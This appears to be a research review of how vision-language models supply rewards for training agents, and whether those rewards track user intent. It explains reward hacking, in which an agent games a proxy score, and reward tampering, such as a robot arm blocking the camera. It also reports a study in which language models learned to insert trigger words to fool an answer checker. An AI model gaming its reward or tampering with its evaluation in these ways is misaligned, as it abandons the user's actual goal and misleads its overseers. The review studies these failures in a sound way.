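# Do reward functions derived from vision-language models stay aligned with user intent, and how are they exploited?

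## What is a vision-language reward, and where can it depart from the user's intent?

A vision-language reward is a score used to train an agent, based on how well images or video of its behaviour match a written description of its task. The score comes from a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images or video together with text and returns either text or a measure of how well the two match. Robots, game-playing agents, programs that operate a computer and image generators have learned from such scores.

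The training method is reinforcement learning. An agent, for instance the software that drives a robot arm, acts according to a policy: a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far. After each action, or after a whole attempt at the task (an episode), the agent receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards the actions that brought more reward, the agent tries again, and the cycle repeats. The quantity that the algorithm pushes up is the expected sum of rewards,

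$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this plain form of the method, the reward is the only place where the task enters. If the number rises for the wrong behaviour, the algorithm will drift towards the wrong behaviour.

### Why put the task in a sentence

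Games have a built-in reward, such as a win or a score, but tasks like answering email don't. The objective of such a task exists only in the user's intentions, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and the user may understand it only implicitly.

So somebody has to write the reward by hand, which is difficult. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja et al., 2023) gives the example of building a house in a simulated world. The programmer can read the complete state of the simulation, but a test for "this is a house" is still difficult to express in code. A physical robot has no such state to read. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes how engineers fall back on rules such as tracking coloured pixels in one part of the camera image to judge whether an object is correctly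 placed. A rule for folding cloth is even harder to write, because it would have to follow many points on the fabric, and the points that matter change from one fold to the next (*RL-VLM-F*; Wang, Sun et al., 2024).

People can supply the reward instead, by watching each episode and marking it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, treat the labour of hand marking and the brittleness of hand-written rules as the main obstacles to reinforcement learning for real robots. Reward modelling, an approach set out by Leike and colleagues, is a partial remedy. People mark some of the behaviour, and a separate model learns to predict their marks and then supplies the rewards. But such a model is often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in its training data, according to Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. People may therefore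 have to start marking again if the robot moves to another kitchen.

A VLM has already learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, so it looks like a way to avoid writing reward functions by hand. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated humanoid whose standard reward covers only standing up, measured by the height of the robot's centre of mass. There was no reward function for kneeling, which the paper specified with the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling".

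### Four ways to get a reward out of a VLM

The most direct way to construct a vision-language reward uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), without asking the model a question. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same fixed length, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on batches of $N$ captioned images. Training raised the similarity between the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs and lowered it for the $N^2-N$ wrong pairings. Afterwards, the embeddings of the text "a photo of a cat" and a photograph of a cat lie close together, an example from *Generative Models* (2026).

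Rocamonde and colleagues turn this closeness into a reward, in a method they call VLM-RM. Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the embedding of the task sentence and $\mathbf{v}_s$ for the embedding of the camera image in situation $s$. The reward is

$$R(s) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_s}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_s\|}.$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The model needs to encode the sentence only once. Each new image gets its own score, so the agent receives a graded reward throughout the episode.

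Much of what an image embedding captures has no bearing on the task, such as the colour of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore add an optional correction. They write a second sentence for the neutral situation ("a humanoid robot"), draw the line $L$ through the embeddings of the two sentences, and pull the image embedding towards that line before scoring it:

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2,$$

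with $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ the image and goal embeddings scaled to length 1. At $\alpha=0$ the formula reduces to the plain cosine. At $\alpha=1$ only the position along the line from "neutral" to "goal" counts, which is risky if that line misses something relevant, so they treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune.

Baumli and colleagues use a binary reward. They compare the image with a list of task sentences, convert the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1, and give a reward of 1 if the probability of the correct sentence exceeds a threshold. The reward therefore depends on what else is on the list. If the alternatives are "open the drawer" and "lift the cup", a picture of a lid lying beside a pot could easily receive the reward for "put the lid on the pot".

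Similarity also has a more basic weakness. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) points out that looking close to the goal does not always mean progress towards it, and *Preference VLM* (2025) says the cosine reward is often too coarse for fine manipulation. For example, a picture of a lid one centimetre out of place differs by only a few pixels from a picture of the lid in place, and most people would caption both the same way.

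Other VLMs produce text, so a developer can get a reward by asking them a question. In SuccessVQA, the method of Du and colleagues, the model receives a short clip and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The yes-or-no answer is the reward. A VLM used this way is a success detector. Du and colleagues trained the model further on videos in which human raters had marked whether the task succeeded and at which frame. A majority vote settled disagreements about success.

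A yes-or-no reward gives an agent no signal for improvement while every attempt still fails. Lee and colleagues have their RoboReward models output a progress reward, a whole number from 1 to 5 based on the episode's final state. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 4 means that a single minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means that every requirement is met. Using this finer scale depends on knowing the task's requirements and which of them are minor, but the task instruction seldom specifies either.

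Wang and colleagues distrust raw scores, which they describe as noisy and inconsistent, and have the VLM compare instead. Their system, RL-VLM-F, follows a recipe that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) laid out in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, with the VLM in the seat of the human judge. The agent acts and stores camera images. The system draws two of them at random and prompts the VLM to describe how well each one achieves the goal. A further prompt turns that description into a label: the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no discernible difference. A separate, smaller network, the reward model $r_\psi$, then learns to give each image a number that reproduces the labels. The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model,

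$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp r_\psi(\sigma^1)}{\exp r_\psi(\sigma^0)+\exp r_\psi(\sigma^1)},$$

which gives the probability that image $\sigma^1$ beats image $\sigma^0$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The policy trains on these scores, produces new images, and the VLM labels new pairs. One property of the formula matters later on. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the fitted reward can rank situations but has no built-in point that means "finished".

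The remaining construction takes the VLM out of the training loop altogether. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, object that querying a large model at every step is slow, that its answers vary from one call to the next, and that nobody can inspect how it arrived at a number. Their system, VLM-CaR, has the VLM write the reward as a program. They show GPT-4 the opening image and ask which part of it is the agent. They show it an image of the finished state and ask what the task must have been. GPT-4 then lists the relevant objects, splits the task into $n$ sub-tasks, and writes code that checks each one. Every completed sub-task pays $1/n$. (Here a picture of the goal carries the user's intent, and GPT-4 has to guess the sentence.)

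Before any training, Venuto and colleagues run the programs on 2 expert episodes and 100 episodes of random actions. Each program must report success in the expert runs and in no more than a small, adjustable share of the random ones; otherwise GPT-4 tries again. The random runs are meant to catch programs that report success when nothing has happened. They are less likely to catch programs that mistake a near miss for success, because random actions seldom get close enough to the goal to produce one. The programs also need a symbolic description of the scene to compute from, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) identifies the lack of a useful one as the limit of this approach.

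### Following one lid onto one pot

Gumbsch and colleagues gave a real robot arm the simple task of closing a pot with a lid it was holding.

Part of the user's intent can be lost at the first step, when the user makes a request. A cook who asks for the lid to be put on a pot wants it seated on the rim, wants the hand to let go, and wants the pot to stay where it was with the soup still inside. Hardly anyone would think of the soup as part of the request until it spilled.

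In ordinary English, a robot arm that holds a lid over a pot has followed the instruction "Cover the pot with the lid." Gumbsch and colleagues had a second VLM rewrite this instruction, checking each new wording against demonstrations labelled by a person. The rewritten instruction adds that the lid must rest stably on the pot and cover the opening, without being tilted or suspended, and that the gripper must not touch the lid or stay over it in a holding pose. This is much more precise, but it still omits the user's reason for covering the pot.

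The camera views the pot from the front, so a lid that sits properly on the near side of the rim but gapes at the back could look closed. The arm can also block the view. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a scoring rule for robot episodes that averages the three highest progress scores instead of using the last one, in part because the final view may be blocked. An episode on the pot task lasts up to 30 steps, but the VLM receives only five frames, so it could miss the arm knocking the pot and steadying it again between two frames. The VLM receives only images, whereas the policy also receives the position of the robot's hand.

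The VLM then has to interpret the frames and output a single character, 1 for complete and 0 for anything else. If the last frame shows the lid a finger's width above the rim, the model can still output 1, even though the picture may contain everything needed for the right answer. It also has no option for "cannot tell", so an unclear image gets a 1 or a 0 with no sign of uncertainty.

Gumbsch and colleagues pass this number straight to the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues' method, RL-VLM-F, instead fits a reward model to the VLM's comparisons of images, which adds another step where the user's intent can be lost. If one image shows the lid seated and another shows it slightly tilted, and the VLM finds no discernible difference, RL-VLM-F discards the pair. The reward model then never trains on the distinction between done and nearly done, so its score for a tilted lid is a guess based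 on other images. Leike and colleagues warn that a learned model is reliable mainly on inputs that resemble its training data, and that a policy keeps producing unfamiliar inputs as it changes.

Finally, the policy may not behave as intended even when the reward is correct, a problem that Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap. This can happen when rewards come too rarely or the agent explores too little. In the pot task, the reward arrives only at the end of each episode. To guard against this problem, Gumbsch and colleagues draw half of every training batch from demonstrations that a person recorded by steering the arm. Without them, an arm that never happened to seat the lid would get a 0 every time, even from a flawless judge, and the algorithm would have nothing to learn from.

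### Proxy, true reward, and three different failures

The proxy reward is the score the agent trains on. The true reward measures whether the agent did the intended task. Researchers keep it out of training and use it to check the proxy. Baumli and colleagues, for example, train on the VLM's score alone and plot it alongside a reward they read from the simulator.

Two kinds of error can separate the proxy from the true reward. In a false positive, the reward model pays for behaviour that did not achieve the task, as with the hanging lid. In a false negative it withholds payment from behaviour that did, perhaps because the gripper hides a lid that is perfectly in place. A reward that ranks some behaviours differently from the user is misspecified, whether or not any agent has taken advantage of it. Reward hacking is what happens if training raises the proxy while the true reward falls or fails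 to rise. (The formal version asks whether any change of policy could raise one and lower the other.)

People often say that a vision-language reward "failed" without saying how, and at least three different things can be meant.

The reward may be too noisy to learn from. If the same lid in nearly the same position gets a 1 in one episode and a 0 in the next, the algorithm cannot identify which actions helped, and neither the proxy nor the true reward rises much. Developers can guard against this by comparing images instead of scoring them, or by averaging the top three scores of an episode. They can also run more episodes so that the noise averages out, though this takes longer.

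A policy can exploit a reward model's errors only if they repeat. Suppose a success detector wrongly rewards 5 of every 100 failed episodes. If those five have nothing in common, they mostly slow learning. If all five show the lid hovering over the pot, a policy that hovers every time collects the reward every time, and more training makes the problem worse by raising the proxy reward but not the true reward. Leike and colleagues distinguish two forms of this failure. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the observations the reward model receives. A robot arm that learned to block the camera would be close to the border between the two.

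When an instruction is incomplete, the reward can depart from the user's intent even though the VLM may be applying the instruction correctly. Suppose a user wants to make soup but tells a robot only to cover the pot. If the arm holds the lid over the pot, the VLM outputs a reward of 1. A more accurate VLM would do the same unless it also inferred what the user left unsaid. Experimental data can hide this failure. If the researchers wrote their true reward from the same short instruction, it will rise along with the VLM reward, and only the user will notice the problem.

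These kinds of departure overlap in practice, since a policy can exploit an omission in the instruction. Identifying a false positive also requires a standard for true success. On the real pot, Gumbsch and colleagues measured true success by whether the robot's hand was within 2.5 centimetres of a target point horizontally and 3.5 vertically. That is a sensible check for an experiment, but it doesn't measure whether the lid is tilted or the gripper has opened. An arm that stopped at the target still gripping the lid would pass this check but fail the rewritten instruction.

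## When has training on a vision-language reward produced the intended behaviour?

Most of the favourable evidence is early work from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of it comes from simulators. In the best-known case, Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used CLIP scores as the reward to train a humanoid, a jointed figure in the MuJoCo physics simulator, on eight tasks. Seven of the tasks had no existing reward function. The researchers described each task in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits", and kept the first wording they tried.

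Each policy trained for 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps. A person then watched 100 episodes per task and estimated what fraction of each one the figure spent in the right pose, using a written rule for that pose. Kneeling, for instance, required both knees on the floor and no loss of balance. An episode counted as a success if the figure met the rule for at least half of the steps.

Five tasks reached a success rate of 100%: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%. Standing on one leg and crossing the arms both had a success rate of 0%, and further changes to the wording and training settings made no major difference. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the figure has round feet. They attribute the poor results for hands on hips and crossed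 arms to CLIP. A figure with its arms crossed looks much like one just standing, and the model may be unable to tell them apart.

These percentages come from a single rater, who co-wrote the paper. The paper describes the procedure as basic and possibly biased, and links to videos so readers can judge for themselves. Bias is a bigger concern for the hands-on-hips pose than for the splits, which are hard to mistake.

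The researchers ran each task four times with different random seeds, saved copies of the policy along the way, and evaluated the copy with the highest CLIP reward. A score of 100% therefore applies only to the run that CLIP scored highest, and doesn't show how many of the four runs learned the pose. But selecting by CLIP reward also makes the result more convincing in one respect. If an odd posture had earned a higher reward than kneeling, evaluating the top-scoring copy would probably have exposed it, but in five tasks that copy did what the sentence described.

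### Realistic images and a large enough model

The success rate for the same kneeling task depended heavily on how the simulator drew the scene. With the standard graphics and camera, it was 36%. More realistic colours for the figure and the background raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly down at the figure raised it to 100%.

Rocamonde and colleagues found a similar effect in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must reach the top of a hill. No agent learned the task from CLIP scores with the very abstract default graphics. After the researchers added textures that made the hill look like a mountain, agents reached 100% under most settings. They attribute this to CLIP's training on photographs, which they say makes its scores more useful for images that resemble photographs. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025)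 similarly reports that similarity rewards in general are often noisy, and that their accuracy depends on the wording of the task and on how well the images match the model's training data.

Model size mattered just as much. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents on the kneeling task using each of four CLIP models as the reward model. The success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest CLIP model then publicly available.

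Rocamonde and colleagues also tested their optional correction with a neutral second sentence, which they call goal-baseline regularisation. Its strength is set by $\alpha$, and $\alpha=0$ switches it off. In the textured MountainCar, a high $\alpha$ gave a reward curve that followed the slope of the hill, so the car would earn more the higher it climbed. The evidence from the humanoid is weaker. All eight success rates above come from runs with $\alpha=0$. When they applied the correction to the three tasks that had failed, $\alpha=0.2$ changed little and higher values made the results worse. The correction did improve the reward for kneeling, but on a measure that involves no training.

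### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

That measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) because the usual test of a reward, training a policy on it and watching the result, can mislead. A good reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad one can still produce good behaviour. In their example, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it heads for C, the worst outcome. Similarly, the kneeling humanoid's success is evidence that kneeling scored well, but we learn little from it about how CLIP ranks the poses that fall short of kneeling.

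The EPIC distance compares the two reward functions themselves. Their numbers can differ a great deal and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. Here $\Phi$ assigns a value to each situation, and the agent in effect gains that value on arriving and gives it back on leaving. Gleave and colleagues first convert each reward into a standard form $C(R)$ that removes any such shaping. They then calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of situations:

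$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\rho(C(R_1),C(R_2))\big)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

For a task like kneeling the calculation becomes simple, because the reward depends only on the pose the figure has reached. The standard form then just subtracts an average, which has no effect on a correlation. Rocamonde and colleagues had one of the authors label a set of images as kneeling or not kneeling, and compared the labels with the CLIP scores:

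$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,\big(m_{\text{goal}} - m_{\text{other}}\big).$$

Here $p$ is the share of images that show the goal pose, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the CLIP scores, and the two $m$'s are the average scores of the goal images and the other images. The correlation is high if kneeling images score well above the others relative to $\sigma$.

The distance between the CLIP rewards and the human labels shrank steadily as the CLIP models grew, but the success rate of the trained policies stayed at zero and then jumped to 100%. A developer could have used the distance to pick the best of the four models, but not to predict which would be good enough to train a successful policy. Goal-baseline regularisation reduced the distance for every model size and helped small models most.

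Gleave and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Regret is the amount of true reward that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function, and for a finite set of situations it is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The important term is $K$. It has to be large enough that $K$ times the frequency of any move in the test collection is at least its frequency under the optimised policies. If a policy discovers a posture that the collection lacks, no finite $K$ will do and the guarantee lapses. Rocamonde and colleagues took their images from a training run with the largest CLIP model, so the collection could easily lack postures that an agent trained on a smaller model would have found. The bound is also loose. They trained the humanoid with $\gamma=0.95$, which makes $16/(1-\gamma)$ equal to 320, whereas an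 agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would collect a discounted total of only 20.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this guarantee covers only policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards, and training often stops well short of an optimal policy. They define regret over all pairs of policies and show that, under this definition, a small EPIC distance does not limit worst-case regret. They propose a family of alternative measures that do limit it, but these require knowing how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which may be feasible for a simulator but is much harder for a kitchen.

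### Many instructions and a steady gap

In 2023, Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader test, training agents to follow many different instructions. Some agents moved through Playhouse, a first-person simulated home, to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. Others used a simulated Android phone to open a named app, either one of ten common apps or one from a longer list with fifty more. The only training reward was their binary CLIP reward.

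Each episode ended as soon as the agent received this reward. The agent therefore could not stay in one wrongly rewarded position and collect the reward repeatedly, as it could with a reward given at every step. A false positive could still end an episode early.

As training raised the VLM reward, the true reward from the simulator also rose. A systematic gap remained between the two, which Baumli and colleagues attributed to the VLM's inaccuracy. But they plotted the VLM reward from training against the true reward on held-out test instructions, so some of the gap may arise because the agent does worse on instructions it had not trained on.

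The researchers observed no reward hacking "within the training budget", meaning that the true reward never dropped while the VLM reward kept rising. This supports the method, because a badly misspecified reward could have failed early on, but the agents improved at the actual tasks throughout training.

The two curves might not have kept rising together with further training. An agent has to stumble on a flaw in the reward before training can reinforce exploiting it, and a longer run or a better learning algorithm gives it more chances to do so. Baumli and colleagues' result holds for the optimisation pressure they applied, meaning how hard training searched for behaviour that raised the proxy reward. Rocamonde and colleagues explicitly left robustness to greater pressure to future work. A steady gap between the curves is also compatible with some exploitation. If an agent earned a constant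 fraction of its rewards from false positives, the true reward would never drop, and the plot would look much the same.

Baumli and colleagues also found that larger models made better reward models, over a range from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They first measured each model's precision (the share of its rewards that went to real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that it rewarded) on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings. Larger models did better on this test, and the agents trained on them earned more true reward. Finding out whether larger models are also harder to exploit would require a test under much stronger optimisation pressure.

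The wording of the instruction also had a noticeable effect. For the phone tasks, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better agents than the more natural command, "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which tend to describe what a picture contains.

### Rewards from comparisons

CLIP rewards did much less well when Wang and colleagues tried them on seven simulated tasks in 2024. Training with these rewards solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. It did not solve the three robot-arm tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole), nor did it solve folding a cloth, straightening a rope, or moving a glass of water without spilling it.

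Wang and colleagues' comparison-based method, RL-VLM-F, beat every other VLM-based reward they tried, on all seven tasks. They also ran a version with labels from the simulator's own reward function, which should be an upper limit. Based on learning curves averaged over five runs, RL-VLM-F matched or exceeded that version on every task except cloth folding. Gemini-Pro performed poorly on cloth folding, so they used GPT-4V, and a usage quota limited them to 500 comparisons, compared with budgets of 10,000 to 20,000 for the other tasks.

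On the sweeping task, RL-VLM-F did better than the supposed upper limit. Wang and colleagues suspect the simulator's hand-written reward was at fault, which includes a term for grasping the cube. An arm can sweep a cube into a hole without grasping it. If they are right, the vision-language reward was closer to the intended task than the hand-written one.

Their results also illustrate why comparisons can work where raw scores don't. They asked the same VLM to rate single images from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model on the ratings. On the drawer task, the reward model learned to output 0 for everything, which left the agent with nothing to learn from. Most of the ratings were probably 0. A comparison still has a right answer if one drawer is slightly more open than the other.

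The VLM mislabelled many pairs of images, mostly those that showed similar progress, but it gave more correct labels than wrong ones on every task. When Wang and colleagues plotted the resulting reward over a perfect attempt at each of the three robot-arm tasks, it repeatedly dipped while the robot was making progress. The reward peaked where progress was greatest for the drawer and ball tasks but not for sweeping, which the agent still learned well. A reward with many small errors can evidently still teach a task if it roughly tracks progress.

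The researchers made the tasks easier in several ways. They moved the camera so that the object sat near the centre of the image, and started the robot's gripper close to it. The policy received exact positions from the simulator, so only the reward model had to use images. They also made the robot arm transparent in those images to keep the VLM's attention on the object. This would have removed a class of possible errors, because an invisible arm can't block the view of a drawer or hold a lid in a position that looks finished. For real robots, they suggest using software to paint the arm out of the image.

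### Rewards written as programs

Venuto and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's reward programs on expert and random episodes, and rejected any that gave false alarms in more than 10% of the random ones. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. They rejected a program that counted the task as done once the agent came close to the key, because this happened in 43% of the random episodes. The replacement checked whether the key had disappeared from the image. This works in a grid world where picking up the key removes it, but on a real table, a hand in front of the key would pass the same check.

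Many programs needed several attempts. GPT-4 failed 11 times to write code that could find an M-shaped block. Venuto and colleagues also point out that a faulty program could pass their test. A program that detects only one of several red blocks would report success when that block is in the bowl, and it would still pass on an expert episode because the expert puts every block in the bowl. They didn't see this happen, but they recommend checking that the reward arrives near the end of the expert episode.

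In MiniGrid, agents with the generated rewards learned faster than agents that received only the built-in reward for finishing. On one of the harder layouts, where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, only the agents with the generated rewards learned the task. Results were also generally better for a simulated arm that pushed or slid a block to a target. There the program paid

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{initial}} - d_{\text{current}}}{d_{\text{initial}}},$$

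where $d$ is the distance from the block to the target. The reward starts at 0, reaches 1 at the target, and turns negative if the arm knocks the block further away.

These experiments are weaker evidence about alignment than they seem, because Venuto and colleagues added the generated reward to the environment's true reward. The agent was therefore always rewarded for real success. The results are good evidence that a VLM can write useful intermediate rewards, but they don't show what an agent would have done with those rewards alone.

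For a third set of tasks, in a simulator called CLIPort, Venuto and colleagues used the programs to score four existing policies of known skill, from random to expert, and did no reinforcement learning. In one task the scores clearly separated all four policies. In the other two, the expert scored about the same as a policy that took a random action 30% of the time.

### What the successes share

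In nearly all of these successes, a single image shows the difference between the finished and unfinished task. A figure doing the splits looks different from one standing up, and an open app fills the phone's screen. When the difference was subtle, as with crossed arms, the CLIP reward failed.

The tasks were also short. The humanoid had 100 steps to reach a single pose, and Baumli and colleagues' agents were done after a single reward. Wang and colleagues mention longer tasks only as future work. A short task has fewer intermediate stages for a reward model to misjudge, and its instruction is less likely to leave out something the user cares about.

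The evidence is strongest for the condition that images look familiar, because Rocamonde and colleagues changed the graphics and kept the task the same. Researchers also worked hardest to create this condition. They repainted the humanoid, moved cameras and hid a robot arm, while Venuto and colleagues fixed the colours of the keys, doors and blocks so that their programs could find them. Such adjustments are much harder outside a simulator, where later reward models for robots have to work.

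The last shared condition is limited training. The humanoid trained for 10 million steps and the MiniGrid agents for 1 million, and none of the four teams set out to train until the reward stopped matching the intended behaviour. Their agents learned that behaviour before they found one that earned more reward, if one existed.

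## Why can a mostly accurate reward fail once an agent optimises it?

In a hypothetical example, a robot trains on the output of a success detector that accepts or rejects each episode. The detector accepts 90% of successful episodes and only 5% of ordinary failures. But it also accepts one pose 95% of the time that never achieves the task, perhaps because the gripper hides the gap between a lid and its pot.

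A policy that succeeds in 60% of episodes and fails in the ordinary way in the rest has an expected reward of

$$0.60\times 0.90 + 0.40\times 0.05 = 0.56.$$

A policy that always strikes the pose gets a reward of 0.95, while even one that succeeds at the task every time gets only 0.90.

An accuracy test could easily miss this flaw. If the test set contains 50% successes, 49% ordinary failures and 1% poses, the share of correct verdicts is

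$$0.50\times 0.90 + 0.49\times 0.95 + 0.01\times 0.05 \approx 0.92.$$

A judge that treated the pose like any other failure would score 92.5% instead of 91.6%. In a test of a few hundred episodes, sampling error would hide that difference.

Accuracy is an average over the episodes in the test set, and training changes which episodes occur. Once the policy strikes the pose every time, the same judge is right 5% of the time. If a behaviour makes up a share $q$ of the test set and the judge's overall error rate is $\varepsilon$, its error rate on that behaviour could be as high as $\varepsilon/q$. If the pose makes up 1% of the test set, developers would need an overall error rate below 0.5% to conclude from the average alone that the judge rejects the pose at least half the time. If a behaviour is missing from the test set, they can't infer the judge's error rate on it from the average.

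### Which proxies are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of this kind of flaw. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

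This means that the proxy ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$, while the true reward reverses that order. For example, $\pi$ could be the policy that always strikes the pose and $\pi'$ the one that succeeds 60% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner when clean. A proxy that gives 1 point each for only the attic and the bedroom never ranks two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic can, because it gives 1 point to a robot that cleans the attic and 0 to a robot that cleans the other two rooms, although the second robot is worth twice as much to the owner. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is safe only if together they matter no more to the owner than any single room the reward includes.

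Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise which rooms it cleans. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's reward. One that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days scores lower on the proxy (0.4) but higher on the owner's reward (1.4).

This is an instance of the paper's main theorem. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions randomly), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Any informative proxy that ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable.

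The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted count of those visits. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small shift in the visit counts raises one total and lowers the other. Stochastic policies can vary by arbitrarily small amounts in any direction, so some policy makes that shift.

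Considering only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an informative proxy that is unhackable on the set without matching the true reward exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Even when such a proxy exists, a particular proxy may still be hackable. The cleaning robot has only eight deterministic policies, and the attic-only reward is hackable on them.

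Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts even the smallest misranking, as well as harmless cases in which some elaborate behaviour would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. For example, an agent might get no proxy reward for solving climate change, but it is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. The proofs also assume a finite number of possible situations, which a robot with a camera doesn't literally have. Most importantly, they stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Whether training finds the exploit depends on the pattern of the errors and on how long the search continues.

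### Random errors and repeatable ones

Imagine a different judge that makes its mistakes by chance. It accepts any failure with probability $a$ and rejects any success with probability $b$, regardless of what the robot did. A policy with success rate $p$ then has an expected reward of

$$a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the agent can raise its reward only by succeeding more often. It therefore couldn't hack this judge, even if the judge were far less accurate than the one with the misleading pose. A systematic error, by contrast, depends on what the agent does.

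Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly, though in language models that do arithmetic rather than in agents judged from images. They used problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and planted errors in the checker. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for up to 500 steps with 256 answers per step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each trained model answered 500 new problems 16 times each.

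| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 16.2 | 20.6 |
| None | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| A random 20% | 89.7 | 84.0 |
| A random 50% | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| All within 10% of the right answer | 54.3 | 69.2 |
| All that contained the word "Certainly" | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| All that contained the word "python" | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random cost the models 3 to 6 percentage points. Accepting every answer with the word "python" in it left them much worse than before training. (Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning.)

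Under the near-miss rule, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, because the models had learned to get roughly the right number. The training algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing once they all receive the same reward. Accuracy therefore plateaued. It didn't fall, because learning to get approximately the right answer is still progress towards getting the right one.

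The "python" rule was much more destructive because the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. With "Certainly", they just put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning.

Egashira and colleagues then tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. The result depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, and those answers tended to be poor. Rewarding it drove accuracy down to about 2%. "Let me verify" was similarly associated with poor answers but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers. Training on correct answers made that phrase even rarer, and accuracy ended at about 89%.

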